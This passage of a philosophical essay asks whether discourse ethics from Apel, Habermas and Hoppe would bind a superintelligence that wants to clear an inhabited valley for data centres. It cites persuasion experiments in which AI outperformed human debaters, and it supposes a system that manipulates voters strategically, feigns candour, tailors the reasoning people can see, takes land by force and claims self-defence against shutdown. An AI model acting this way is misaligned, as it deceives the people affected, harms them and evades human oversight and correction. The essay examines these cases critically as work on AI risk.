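Apel, Habermas and Hoppe all rely on the idea that argument has a purpose of its own, which people take on by arguing. In 2026, the *Journal of Libertarian Studies* published both a defence of Hoppe's version and an attack on it. Theodoro (2026), in *Metaethics*, rebuilds the argument around two new concepts, monstration and decision. He maintains that the rebuilt argument proves property rights without assuming any value judgements or committing the naturalistic fallacy, roughly the mistake of inferring what ought to be from facts alone. The critics deny that Hoppe's own argument can do this, and several of their objections would also apply to the debate in the valley.

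They begin with the point that the same action can serve different purposes. People buy apples to eat, sell or give away, so the purchase alone doesn't show what the buyer wants. People likewise argue to resolve a conflict, to win a debating prize, to outdo a rival, or because somebody has forced them to. Hoppe holds that arguing about norms aims both at the truth and at avoiding conflict peacefully. But someone with no stake in a dispute can wonder who is right, and someone who wants peace can appeal to the other side's interests without making any claim about norms.

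Hoppe could answer that speech without the right purpose isn't really argument. The critics say his thesis then becomes the tautology that people who argue with a certain purpose have that purpose, and nothing follows about a speaker who lacks it. People can also justify a claim without arguing in this narrow sense, because they can give sound reasons in bad faith. The system might argue that the dam is safe purely to win votes, and a resident who checked its calculations could still learn from them that the dam is safe.

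People argue from various motives, and the critics conclude rather quickly that argument has no purpose of its own. Chess players compete for money, for company or to pass the time, yet the aim of chess is still checkmate, and anyone who ignored it completely would only be moving pieces around. Kettner's claim that argument aims at a reasoned consensus is most plausible as a claim about the practice, not about everyone's motives. But a grandmaster who takes a bribe to lose doesn't contradict himself by playing badly. He pretends to pursue the aim of the game while pursuing another. The system can do the same with argument, so even if argument has an aim, the tautology objection still leaves premise 2 without support.

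Critics also object that people who deny a norm do not disprove their own claim by speaking, as someone who says "I do not exist" does. They argue that no norm can be a precondition of speech, because norms concern what should happen, not what can happen. The slave-owner and his tutor could argue about geometry whatever rights the tutor had. At most, people who argue have to believe in the norm, and, as Stroud objected to arguments like Apel's, a belief that people cannot avoid may still be false.

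The critics also point out that people can deny a norm silently. Before defending a claim, a speaker must have judged privately that it is true, or at least that it may be. The system could therefore decide before the debate that the residents' interests count for nothing. If it never said so, it would never perform the contradiction that Apel describes. It would discuss floods, jobs and compensation without raising the subject of equal standing.

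### What a system would have to do to learn from people

Defenders of premise 2 have a better answer than the parasitism argument. A system that attended to what people said only to choose the replies that would win votes would never learn from the residents where its plan was wrong. Suppose the farmer says that the dam would stand on an old landslide. A soothing reply may win the most votes, but if he is right, the data centres could end up under water. To find out, the system has to assess his reason and change its beliefs if the reason is good. To that extent, it is treating the question as one to be settled by reasons.

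*On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (Monti, 2026) quotes a stronger claim by Habermas, that we can understand reasons "only insofar as they are taken seriously as reasons and evaluated". If that were true, even a manipulator would have to evaluate the residents' reasons, because it would need to understand them to predict which replies would work.

But prediction may not require this. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their predictor on how far people's opinions moved, not on whether the reasons given were good. The predictor may have learned to recognize good reasons to some extent, but its training rewarded this only as far as it helped predict opinions.

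A system can also learn from people without arguing with them. Almotahari quotes a distinction between "a person's telling me something" and my being able to tell something by observing him. A doctor can learn from a patient's slurred speech while ignoring what the patient is saying. The system could likewise treat the farmer's alarm as a reading from a faulty sensor and drill a borehole. This works less well when the system needs the reasoning itself. If a retired engineer sends in a page of calculations, the system has to work through them to find out whether they are correct, because observing her will not show this.

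So a system that wants to learn from human reasoning must take some human reasons seriously at least some of the time. But it need not argue in earnest about everything, or tell people what it has concluded from their reasons. It could work through the engineer's calculations, find that she is right, and write back that there is nothing to worry about. More importantly, its goal would determine what it wanted to learn. A system that wants computing capacity needs to know whether the dam will hold, but it has no comparable need to know whether it is entitled to build it, which is the question on which the residents' standing depends. And if it could learn nothing useful from humans, as critics of the next premise suppose, it would lack even this limited reason to argue in earnest.

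### What experiments on persuasion have found

The dozen drafts in the valley example come from the largest of the recent experiments on political persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with a control group's. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims the models made, using a language model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

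About 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but several changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The differences below are in percentage points.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the reply with the best predicted effect, in open-source models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training the same models on the most persuasive earlier conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
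| Using a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling a model to use made-up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The most effective prompt was an instruction to give facts and evidence. It was 27 per cent more persuasive than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. But under that prompt, only 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other prompts. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that 29.7 per cent of its claims would be false, compared with an average of 16 per cent across the conditions they tested.

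The models seem to have persuaded people by making many claims rather than by lying. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, and false claims had no extra effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Accuracy probably suffered as a side effect, because models pushed to produce more facts produced less accurate ones. One would expect this from strategic speech, where the speaker isn't opposed to the truth but cares about it only when it helps.

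Choosing replies by their predicted effect reduced accuracy slightly, by about two points. This is the most relevant figure for the valley, and it is not alarming by itself. But the program chose among a dozen or so drafts written by a model much weaker than a superintelligence. A superintelligence could search far more widely for the most effective reply, and might find misleading ones that no present model would write.

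*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The strongest human group was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, averaged eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who at first opposed the position being argued, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders.

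The AI models' advantage came largely from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached, and its average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. In these experiments, too, persuasiveness was more closely related to the total number of claims than to the number of accurate ones. The share of false claims a persuader made had almost no correlation (0.05) with the hearers' sense that it had lied or made things up.

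In a separate test, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, while professional canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased it by 6.6 pence.

The 48 per cent is not a forecast for the valley, because the participants had volunteered for paid surveys on public policy, and people will surely defend their own homes harder than their opinions on taxation. The AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. But the residents vote on a single day, and the system could start talking to them shortly before it. In both sets of experiments, humans had instructed the models to persuade, so the results show how well strategic argument can work, not how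 often a system would choose it. They do undermine one possible reason to accept premise 2, that a speaker must care about the truth to be good at convincing people.

### Whether today's chatbots argue at all

Present chatbots may be neither earnest nor strategic. Monti argues that they perform communication without being communicative agents. He starts from Habermas's three kinds of claim. A person's claims to truth draw on experience of the world, claims to rightness on relations with other members of society, and claims to sincerity on an inner life. Monti thinks chatbots have no such experience, relations or inner life, so any claims in their sentences come second-hand from the people who wrote their training text. He adds that chatbots cannot question their developers' rules. If a developer bans a word, the chatbot cannot use it, and cannot contest or revise the ban. When a chatbot convinces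 someone, it does not come to share the conviction, even if it produces a sentence saying that it does.

Almotahari reaches a similar conclusion from what we owe to those we talk to. If language models had discursive respect for us, we would have to respect them in return. He thinks we owe present models no such respect, and infers that they have none for us. This argument is only as strong as our confidence about what we owe them, and someone unsure whether models had discursive respect would probably be just as unsure whether we owe them respect.

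If Monti is right, a present-day chatbot produces sentences without claiming anything, like the tape recorder that played the millionaire's will, so it could not commit a performative contradiction. Premise 2 would then fail for chatbots even if nobody had designed them to manipulate anyone.

Monti's reasons apply less clearly to the system in the valley. It has a goal of its own, and it might be able to revise its own rules and to test what it says using river gauges, drilling rigs and years of dealings with people. The example of the banned word is weak even for current models, since an employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement cannot lift it either, and can still argue sensibly about whether it is fair. The point about an inner life is harder to dismiss, because we don't know whether a superintelligence would have one. But a speaker may not need feelings to try to find out whether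 a claim is true, so an earnest machine remains possible. Monti's account does show that fluent argument is poor evidence that a machine is earnest.

### How the residents might tell the difference

The obvious test is to question the system hard and see whether its case holds up. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) applied a similar test to nine leading language models, using 200 moral dilemmas with no clear answer. A judge model identified the type of argument behind each verdict and asked the critical questions that apply to that type. Two judge models then scored the replies. Most of the models defended themselves well, although two failed at least one criterion in about half of their defences. The models contradicted themselves outright or abandoned their original argument in only about 2 per cent of the scored defences.

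However, a competent system that argued only to get its way could also hold up under questions. A result from Henselmans and colleagues is more useful. They compared the reasoning that a model produced before its verdict with the justification it then gave to the reader. For each model they could compare, the two used different types of argument in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences were about twice as common in the justifications as in the reasoning, perhaps because they are easier to defend in a few lines. This need not be deceptive, as people also tidy up their reasons for an audience. But if the system's private reasoning was all about votes and its public argument was all about the common good, the residents would have good reason to think it was arguing only to get its way.

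People may never see the system's private reasoning. One of the nine models returned its reasoning only in encrypted form, and two others returned summaries, which may not match the actual reasoning. A superintelligence that knew people were reading its reasoning could also tailor it to them.

The residents could look for other signs in the debate itself. An earnest speaker volunteers facts that hurt its case, so the system should mention the empty plateau 40 miles away before anyone else finds it. It should also give everyone the same reasons. If it tells people upstream that the floodwater will go down the valley, and people downstream that the dam will hold it back, they can discover the contradiction by comparing messages. Finally, it should be willing to write briefly and wait while people check what it says. This would hardly hinder a speaker that wants the residents to judge its reasons,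 but the experiments suggest it would remove much of the advantage of one that relies on volume.

All these signs are better at exposing a clumsy manipulator than a very capable one. A system that can predict how people will react to each reply can also predict how they will react if it seems candid. It would mention the plateau if doing so would gain more trust than it lost, keep its story consistent because it expected people to compare messages, and agree to every limit on its speech that the residents proposed. When the honest answer is also the most persuasive, an earnest system and a strategic one might send the same words. To tell them apart, the residents would need someone who could inspect the system's workings and understand how it chose those words.

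The strongest sign that the system argues in earnest would be that it meets an objection it cannot answer, says so, and gives up the valley it wanted. A system that argued only to get the land would seldom do that. But if it also wanted ten other valleys, it might decide that a reputation for losing arguments gracefully was worth more than this one.

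## Checking whether the system needs to argue with humans at all

A system with enough machinery would not need to win a vote or an argument. Suppose it controls a fleet of excavators, and one night it closes the road and starts clearing an inhabited valley. It has asked nobody for permission, answered no letters and made no claim about what it may do. The residents lose their homes, but the system's conduct does not contradict anything it has said.

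Premise 3, that the system cannot do without earnest argument, would rule this case out. To protect the residents, the premise has to mean earnest argument with humans, because a system might need argument but get all of it elsewhere.

### Habermas's answer to the silent sceptic

The same problem arises with people. A moral sceptic who sees that arguing would commit him to certain norms can decline to argue. He doesn't announce that he rejects the norms, and he gives no reasons for keeping quiet. Nobody can convict him of a performative contradiction, because he asserts nothing.

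Habermas answers that the sceptic still has a family, neighbours and a job, and deals with all of them by talking. He asks for reasons, gives them, and mostly expects people to mean what they say. He can refuse to discuss moral philosophy, but he cannot stay out of communication for long. Habermas thought anyone who seriously tried would lose his sanity or his life.

In the introduction to Habermas's *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1990), the American philosopher Thomas McCarthy explains why people would lose so much by leaving. People become individuals by growing up among others who recognise them, so their identities depend on those relationships. This makes them vulnerable to one another, so they need guarantees of mutual consideration to protect both themselves and the relationships.

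According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas claims that societies like ours have no substitute for language as a way of coordinating what people do, so their members cannot avoid communicating or the presuppositions that come with it. But this necessity is "weak", because it depends on contingent facts about what Habermas calls "the species of talking animals", and more particularly about people in modern societies. It therefore gives no reason to expect that a superintelligence would also need to communicate with humans.

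Even among humans, the answer is too weak to help the residents. Habermas may well be right that nobody can stop communicating with everybody, but it doesn't follow that anyone has to communicate with a particular group he would rather ignore. A landlord can evict his tenants without answering any of their letters and still talk all day to his wife, his bank and his lawyer.

### What a superintelligence shares with talking animals

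A superintelligence that learned language from human writing, as present language models do, would have got many of its concepts from people. But it wouldn't necessarily still need people, just as a woman who learned Welsh from her grandmother can go on thinking in Welsh after her grandmother has died.

A defender of premise 3 could reply that speakers of a language need a living community to correct their use of it. The last speaker of a language has nobody to tell her that she has begun to misuse a word. The worry is reasonable, but the system could compare its usage with billions of stored pages or with the usage of other machines. It might need some kind of community, or at least the records of one, but not the residents.

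The system could also have substitutes for language that humans lack. Copies of one program could share a memory, or inspect each other's code instead of asking what the others intend. Habermas says modern societies already coordinate people without requiring them to reach an understanding, through money in the economy and power in bureaucracies. He thinks both must remain anchored in ordinary life, where people talk things over. That is plausible for humans, who would hardly accept banknotes or obey officials without much shared understanding. It is much less obvious why a fleet of excavators run by a single program would need that understanding.

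The system would be vulnerable to the residents, who could cut its cables and whose labour or consent it might need for some things. It would therefore need their cooperation, which it could perhaps buy or compel. But nothing suggests that it would lose its sense of who it was if 10,000 people in a valley stopped recognising it. A system that people had trained through years of conversation to depend on their recognition might find silence as hard to bear as we do. But its designers would have had to make it that way, and a superintelligence without that dependence seems just as possible.

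Whether a machine can argue is a separate question. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, draws on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who explains what a sentence means by what would be a reason for it and what it would be a reason for. Marchettoni concludes that an AI system can inhabit the "space of reasons", where beings justify what they think and do, if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons. He does not think the extreme complexity of neural networks prevents this. If he is right, a superintelligence could be a proper partner in argument. But premise 3 requires that the system be unable to avoid arguing, and the ability to argue does not establish that.

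A related view makes it harder for a system to opt out of arguing with others. In *Ethical Consequences of Autonomous AI*, Lo Presti (2020) sets out what he calls normative rationalism, which holds that one is responsible for knowing something as well as for acting. Responsibility requires at least two beings who can each accept it and attribute it to the other. Suppose a man asserts that it is raining in Rio but accepts no commitment about what reason he or anyone else has to think so. On this view, he does not count as believing it, whatever is going on in his brain. A system that never answered to anyone would then have no beliefs about the valley either.

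This would make argument necessary for having a mind, which is a far stronger claim than Habermas's, but a system could still take the valley without arguing. Lo Presti himself calls an artificial system autonomous if it can independently choose and carry out behaviour that achieves its goal. A system could do that without answering to anyone, and the excavators would arrive whether or not the states guiding them counted as beliefs.

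### Apel's claim about solitary thought

Apel (1978) argues in *Transcendental Semiotics and the Paradigms of First Philosophy* that the commitment arises before anyone speaks. He starts from Charles Sanders Peirce's definition of a sign as something that stands for something to somebody, which means there is no sign without an interpreter. We know the world through signs, and our knowledge can be valid for others only if they can share the signs' meaning. Plato described thinking as the soul's voiceless dialogue with itself, and Apel infers that even solitary thought "must participate in the structure of public argumentation". Anyone who claims that something is valid offers the claim to "any virtual member of an unlimited community of argumentation", who may confirm or contest it.

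In his essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr's collection, he draws the moral consequence that human beings can never have a purely strategic relationship with each other, because they have to share meaning and truth with others to think validly at all. He thinks even someone who only raises a relevant question has already accepted the norms of argument.

This seems to apply to the silent system. Before it sent the excavators, it must have assessed whether the rock would bear the weight of a data centre and concluded that it would. On Apel's account, that conclusion is a claim that the farmer or anyone else could contest, so the system joined the argument even though it said nothing.

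The system might try to escape by supposing that its conclusions are valid only for minds like its own. Apel has a good reply to a similar objection, that we can never set aside our individual biographies and social backgrounds when we judge. People who say this claim it is true of everyone, so they are appealing to a "we" that has set those things aside. Likewise, to say that reasons hold only for machines of a certain design would be to make a claim about all reasoners. Besides, a system that wants to know whether the rock will hold has no use for an answer that is true only for machines.

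So Apel is probably right that solitary thought is public in form, but this commits a solitary thinker to very little. Suppose a lighthouse keeper works out the time of high tide. If he is right, anyone who checked his figures would agree, and if a sailor showed him a mistake, he would have to correct it. His claim is open to everyone in the sense that anyone's correction could be right, but he has not promised to show sailors his figures or give them a say in how he runs the lighthouse.

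The system's private conclusions about the valley can all be of this sort. It may conclude that clearing the land will produce more computing capacity than any alternative. If that is true, the residents would have to admit it too, just as a householder might have to admit that her back window is the easiest way in. But the system has not thereby claimed that it may take the valley, any more than a burglar who notices the window has claimed that he may climb through it. Under Apel's argument, a claim that it may take the valley would be open to the residents' objections, but the system does not need to make that claim, even to itself.

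A defender might insist that anyone who acts for a reason takes the action to be justified. The system does regard clearing the land as justified by its goal, but that doesn't mean it can justify the action to the people who live there. An article in Epoché Magazine defending Habermas considers someone who tells himself that he ought to be cruel because he enjoys it. According to the article, he can establish alone only that he wants to be cruel, because a norm becomes valid only through argument with others. Even if this is right, and the silent system is not entitled to think it has a right to the valley, it can still want the computing capacity, and that is enough for it to start the excavators.

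Habermas's own position makes Apel's argument harder to use here. McCarthy reports that for Habermas, arguments that someone plays out in his own mind "are no substitute for real discourse", so the system could not justify taking the valley just by thinking about it. But if private thinking is no substitute for discourse, it may also not commit the thinker to everything that real discourse would.

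### Three systems that never speak to humans

A more practical reason to think that a superintelligence would need to argue is that anyone who works alone makes mistakes he cannot see, and the usual remedy is to let other people look for them. Whether the system would need the residents for this depends on where else it could find critics.

A system that reasons entirely alone can raise objections to its own plans and then test them. A borehole may show that it has misjudged the rock, and a flood will certainly show that it has misjudged the river. On questions of this kind, a solitary thinker can quite reliably learn of its mistakes from physical evidence, though sometimes only after great damage.

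Moral questions are different, because no physical test will show the system that it has wronged someone. If it sets its own standards of right and wrong and alone judges whether it has met them, then whatever seems right to it will count as right, and it hardly has a standard at all. That would be a serious problem for a machine that wanted moral knowledge, but one that wants computing capacity can check its progress by measuring how much it has.

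A system might instead debate with copies of itself, perhaps 10,000 of them, one for each resident. Exact copies with the same information are poor critics, much like the several copies of the morning paper that Wittgenstein imagined someone buying to make sure that what it said was true. But the system could send one copy to study landslides for a month and another to study floods. They would then know different things, and each would have to weigh what the other told it. This might also meet Lo Presti's condition that responsibility needs at least two beings, provided the copies could really hold each other to account.

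These debates could be earnest, and the system might find them indispensable. But all the copies want more computing capacity, so none would have a motive to ask whether they should leave the valley alone. They could debate for a century without considering the residents' standing.

The best case for premise 3 is a system that debates with other AIs. Suppose another AI wants the valley as a forest in which to study beetles, and objects that the first system has no right to the land. If the first system answered with reasons, it would be making the kind of claim that Apel needs. We can also imagine machines that developed by arguing with one another and had no other way to coordinate their plans. Habermas's necessity would hold for them much as it does for us.

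Even in that society, a machine's indispensable partners would be other machines. So if premise 3 requires only earnest argument, it might be true of some superintelligences, but if it requires argument with humans, it is false of any that can act alone or find all its partners among machines. The best a defender can do is show that machines that argue only with one another thereby accept humans as partners too. Suppose the two AIs agree that one of them will have the valley and the other a forest further north. Apel would object, as he does to the agreement between mafia factions, that it harms other people. That objection shows that the machines are inconsistent only if the residents already belong to the community that the machines address with their claims.

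### People whom the system never addresses

Apel would certainly say that humans belong to the communication community, since for him it includes anyone who can use language, invited or not. This makes sense for claims to truth. If a mathematician publishes a faulty proof, it is faulty even if the only person who could spot the error is a schoolgirl he has never heard of.

But the mathematician doesn't have to go and find her. If she writes to him, he cannot dismiss her objection because she is nobody, and it would be dishonest to burn her letter because he suspected she was right. Until she writes, her being a member of the community doesn't change what he must do in practice.

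No actual discussion can include everyone a norm affects, since some of them are not yet born. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that Habermas therefore permits "advocatory" discourse, in which the people present imagine the points of view of those who are absent. In the extreme case, two people might deliberate on behalf of everyone else. Critics reply that this would differ little from one person thinking the matter through alone.

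The critics' point becomes much more pressing if a superintelligence could predict what the residents would say. If people are included to make sure every good objection is heard, two machines could achieve that without anyone in the valley knowing about the discussion.

One could answer that people have to reach agreement together. The philosopher Christopher McMahon distinguishes two kinds of agreement that Habermas's principle could require. On the weaker kind, a norm is valid if each person separately judges in its favour, and a sufficiently good predictor could find that out without asking anyone. On the stronger kind, everyone has to reach the judgement jointly, so no prediction could replace it. McMahon thinks the stronger kind is incoherent, because each participant would have to wait for everyone else's judgement before forming their own, and nobody would have any reason to judge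 in the first place.

He may be right about joint judgement but, more simply, even an accurate forecast of someone's answer can't replace the answer. If a patient is awake, a surgeon must ask her before operating, even if he is certain she would agree, and he must not operate if she unexpectedly says no. The system would respect the residents only if their refusals bound it in the same way.

However, the surgeon has to ask because the patient has authority over her own body, not because he needs to find out whether the operation is a good idea, which he might know better than she does. Apel's unlimited community seems to include the residents only as people whose objections might be correct, and a system could include them all in that sense without ever asking them anything.

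### When people cannot follow the reasons

A large enough gap in ability might exclude humans from the community. *The Notebooks of Schubert Ogden* quotes Apel as saying that the unlimited community must have "a sufficiently shared and clear language" in which to formulate its problems and their possible solutions. The residents and a superintelligence may not share such a language. The case for the data centres might depend on concepts that no human has ever had, so that even the retired engineer could only check a few of its predictions against her instruments.

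This need not disqualify the residents. They could leave the geology to experts, as Kettner allows, and still judge whether they should lose their homes. Apel also accepts that any real discussion needs limits on time and topics, and that it needs people with special competence to represent others.

It would be harder for them if the gap extended to values. Suppose the system wants the valley for reasons that it thinks are morally important and that no human could understand. It might then see the residents as we see a dog at the vet's. We cannot explain the injection to the dog, and we don't treat its growling as an objection, though we may care about it very much. If humans were in the dog's position, they might still deserve kindness because they can suffer, but discourse ethics could not explain why.

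But unlike a dog getting an injection, the residents can ask why this is being done to them, and can tell when they haven't been given an answer about why they have to leave. They keep this ability even when the other party is cleverer, and it seems to be the ability that matters most for being someone's partner in argument.

The system would also be partly responsible for the gap, because a superintelligence could presumably explain most of its reasons in words the residents would understand, with examples and as much patience as they needed. A landlord who wrote his leases in Latin could not fairly claim that his tenants had no objections to the terms. The superintelligence would explain itself if it wanted the residents as partners, but if it needed nothing from them, it could let the gap grow until they could discuss very little with it.

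Artificial persons might not have the same reasons to respect human persons as humans have to respect each other. People developed their habits of mutual respect among beings with similar needs and roughly similar powers. A being with a radically different nature might recognise that we are persons and still have needs that left no room for us.

Lo Presti argues that a machine that far surpassed us in computing power would not be a better judge of proper conduct. If human intelligence were only a complex way of classifying and responding to stimuli, a more complex machine would have more of it and might seem entitled to overrule us. But he prefers the view that intelligence depends on a social practice in which beings hold each other responsible, and that computing power alone gives nobody authority over that practice. This is a good answer to a machine that claims the right to decide for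 the residents because it is cleverer than they are, but it would not stop a machine that closed the road without claiming any such right.

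## Checking whether fair debate commits the system to fair treatment

Suppose the system gives the residents a completely fair debate. It invites all 10,000 of them, lets them speak for as long as they like, answers truthfully and threatens nobody. It sincerely argues that it is permitted to take the valley. One resident raises an objection that the system cannot answer, and it admits this to the meeting but starts excavating the valley the next morning.

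Premise 4 is that equal standing governs conduct outside the debate. If so, the system cannot consistently treat the schoolteacher's objection as decisive in the village hall but her refusal as irrelevant at her garden gate. People who worry about AI risk can reply that the rules of a debate govern only the debate, so a system could follow all of them and still disregard humans whenever it acts.

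### Which rule the system has broken

The system complied with Alexy's rules, which let everyone take part, question anything and express their needs, and forbid coercion that would stop people from doing so. It also said only what it believed and gave reasons when people asked for them. None of these rules covers what the system does with land or excavators.

Students often do something similar. In a seminar on whether it is wrong to eat meat, a student might defend eating it, find that he cannot answer the objections, admit this, and then have steak for dinner. He has not broken any rule of the seminar. If he now believes that eating meat is wrong, his dinner conflicts with that belief, but it would conflict just as much if he had reached the belief alone. The conflict therefore does not come from his having argued with anyone.

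If the system had promised that the better reasons would decide what it built, it would have broken its promise. Suppose instead that it said only that it wanted to find out whether it was entitled to the valley. Eventually someone would ask, "If you lose, will you leave us alone?" Since the system answers truthfully, it would have to say no. Many residents would then go home. Those who stayed would have no say in the decision, but they could still help find out whether the system was entitled to the valley, and the system could still sincerely want to know.

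The rule against coercion gives the residents a little more protection. People cannot speak freely if they expect to be punished for what they say. A worker, for example, will keep a complaint about her manager to herself unless she knows he won't sack her for it. Likewise, the debate would not be free if the residents had reason to fear that the system would flatten only the houses of those who spoke against it. Premise 4 is therefore true to the extent that a fair debate requires some restraint after it is over.

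But the system takes every house, whatever its owner said, so nobody had a reason to keep quiet. The system could also easily meet Kettner's requirement that a debate stay open to new people and reasons. It could move the residents to a distant city and still answer their letters.

### Apel on discourse "unburdened of action"

Apel anticipated the objection. In his essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr's collection, he imagines a critic who grants that arguing commits people to certain norms but says these norms belong to a special ethics of discourse "unburdened of action". In such a discourse, people set aside what they want to gain or defend and ask only whether claims hold. Outside it, they still have to look after themselves, their families or their countries. The critic concludes that the norms of discourse do not apply to practical conflicts of interest, even those between the people arguing.

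Apel accepts part of this. He agrees that argument rests on an artificial separation between seeking agreement through reasons and pursuing one's own ends, which he traces to Socrates' contrast between his own discussions and the rhetoric of the Sophists. He also agrees that no actual conversation fully achieves this separation. But he denies that the norms apply only inside the discussion. He says that anyone who argues seriously has already accepted discourse as "the only conceivable instance of justification and legitimation", rather than just one way of using language among others. "Instance" here means something like a court, to which disputed claims from every area of life must be brought.

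This reply prevents the system from treating the debate and the building work as separate subjects, because every justification it offers for the work leads back to the argument it lost. If a reporter at the roadside asks what right it has to clear the houses, it cannot answer that engineering has its own standards. If it produces a permit, she can ask whether the government was entitled to grant one. If it says that the data centres will benefit millions of people, the schoolteacher may already have answered that claim.

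But the system might not offer the reporter a justification, and Apel's wording allows for this. He says that people must settle a conflict by the norms of discourse if they are to find out rationally whose claims are justified, and not just bargain or fight, but the system has chosen force. Apel adds that those who ask whether an ethics is binding have already recognised that they should look for a solution by argument. That may be true of someone who asks in order to decide what to do, but the student in the seminar asked a moral question without agreeing that the answer would decide what he ate for dinner.

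The comparison with a court also fails because a real court can compel a defendant to appear and send bailiffs if he ignores the judgment, while Apel's court deals only with claims. If the residents claimed that the system is not entitled to their valley, the system could decline to contest this, and they would win by default but still lose their homes.

Apel makes a related point against Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who justified the state by a contract among self-interested people. Apel argues that such people have good reason to sign, but each can privately intend to break the contract whenever he could get away with it, and so profit from everyone else's obedience. He concludes that self-interest cannot be the basis of ethics. But someone can also enter a debate while privately intending to ignore the outcome, even if he sincerely wants to know what it will be.

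Apel also does not think that people must always act on the norms of discourse. A politician responsible for a country cannot assume that her opponents will follow them. Even if two leaders negotiating disarmament both accept the norms in good faith, neither can be certain that the other does, so each has to keep some means of defence. Apel calls this the basic paradox of political ethics. He asks responsible people to protect what is in their care while working, over the long term, towards conditions in which argument could settle such conflicts.

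A superintelligence could exploit this concession. It might say that it needs the valley to be safe, because humans can switch it off and it cannot be certain they won't. This would be a poor excuse in the valley case, because the residents have threatened nothing and the system wants their land for computing. However, more computing capacity would make almost any system harder to switch off, so a superintelligence could usually claim self-defence. Apel's norms therefore restrain conduct least when the two sides do not trust each other, which is what people who worry about AI risk expect.

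### The missing step in Habermas's theory

Habermas does not defend premise 4 in the form the argument needs. In *Communicative Ethics* (1998), he says that equal rights to speak and the duty to be truthful are a matter of "argumentative duties and rights, not of moral duties and rights". Letting everyone into a discussion does not imply that any norm of action binds everyone. The ban on coercion covers arguing, not "interpersonal relations outside of this practice". On this account, the system violates no rule of argument when it sends in the excavators.

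He hoped to reach morality less directly, using two principles. Under the discourse principle, a norm can claim to be valid only if everyone concerned could accept it as a participant in a practical discourse. The principle of universalization is a test for moral norms. People work out the foreseeable consequences and side effects for each person's interests and values if everybody followed the norm. The norm is valid if everyone concerned could jointly accept those consequences without coercion.

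The residents would be much safer if the system had to accept the principle of universalization. Take the norm that whoever can get the most computing capacity out of a piece of land may have it. If everybody followed it, 10,000 people would lose their homes. They could hardly accept that, so the norm would be invalid. The principle would matter outside the village hall because it applies to norms for how people act, whereas Alexy's rules cover only how they argue.

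Habermas originally wanted to derive the principle logically from the rules of discourse and what he called a weak idea of what it means to justify a norm. The reasoning is roughly as follows. If everyone concerned can take part on equal terms, and nobody deceives or pressures anyone, then only reasons can decide the outcome. The participants also want to agree, and a reason that ignores someone's interests will not convince that person. So only reasons that give equal weight to everybody's interests can succeed, and the norms that survive will be ones that everyone can accept.

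But people can hear everyone without thinking that a norm needs everyone's acceptance. Suppose an economist joins the debate in the valley and proposes that a country may move a small number of people against their will whenever the benefit to others is large enough. She lets the residents speak, believes what she says and puts no pressure on anybody. She counts the residents' losses at full value and finds that the gains elsewhere are greater. Her norm still fails the principle of universalization, because the residents could not accept its consequences.

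Yet she has not contradicted anything she accepted by arguing. Habermas could say that she has to aim at everyone's agreement. She does, in that she wants everyone to see that she is right, but she doesn't think a norm is invalid just because the people who lose by it would never accept their losses. To refute her, the residents would need a reason why a country may not sacrifice a few people for many, and the rules of discourse do not contain one.

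The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that none of Habermas's critics and at most one of his followers think the derivation works. Habermas changed it several times. He first argued from universalization to the discourse principle, and later in the opposite direction. He also added stronger premises, and came to describe universalization as a proposal that people reach "abductively", by looking for the best explanation of what they already do. He even denied that anyone could justify universalization by pointing to a performative contradiction. If he was right, a system can reject universalization without contradicting itself.

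In 1998 Habermas supported the proposal with a story about people in a modern society who no longer share a religion or a way of life but still have conflicts that they regard as moral. He assumes that they don't want to settle these by violence, or even by compromise, and that they remain determined to deliberate when it is difficult. He suggests that they could look for common ground in the practice of deliberating itself, since they have little else in common. This seems sensible for people in their position, but a system that is content to use excavators doesn't need common ground to settle a conflict.

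A system that did accept the principle might use it against the residents. If everybody followed the norm that nobody may take land from the people who live on it, the system would get less computing capacity. If the system is one of those concerned, its acceptance counts as well. It could refuse to accept the norm, and then neither its own norm nor the one that protects the valley would be valid. Habermas would answer that participants must be willing to revise how they see themselves and must give reasons that hold for everyone, not only for themselves. People can usually do this because they have many interests and can give up some for the sake of others. It is much less clear what this would mean for a system with a single final goal.

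There is still one way a debate can commit the system to treating the residents well. Habermas holds that moral obligations come from the norms that people justify in a discourse, not from the rules they follow while discussing them. If the schoolteacher's objection convinces the system that it may not take the valley, the system is committed to leaving the houses and fields there alone.

However, the residents get this protection only by winning the debate. Equal standing was supposed to protect a shepherd who cannot put his reasons into words just as much as it protects the schoolteacher. If the residents had argued badly, or if nobody had been convinced, the system would have given them the same fair hearing but would not have been committed to leaving them alone.

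### Whether Hoppe's rights outlast the argument

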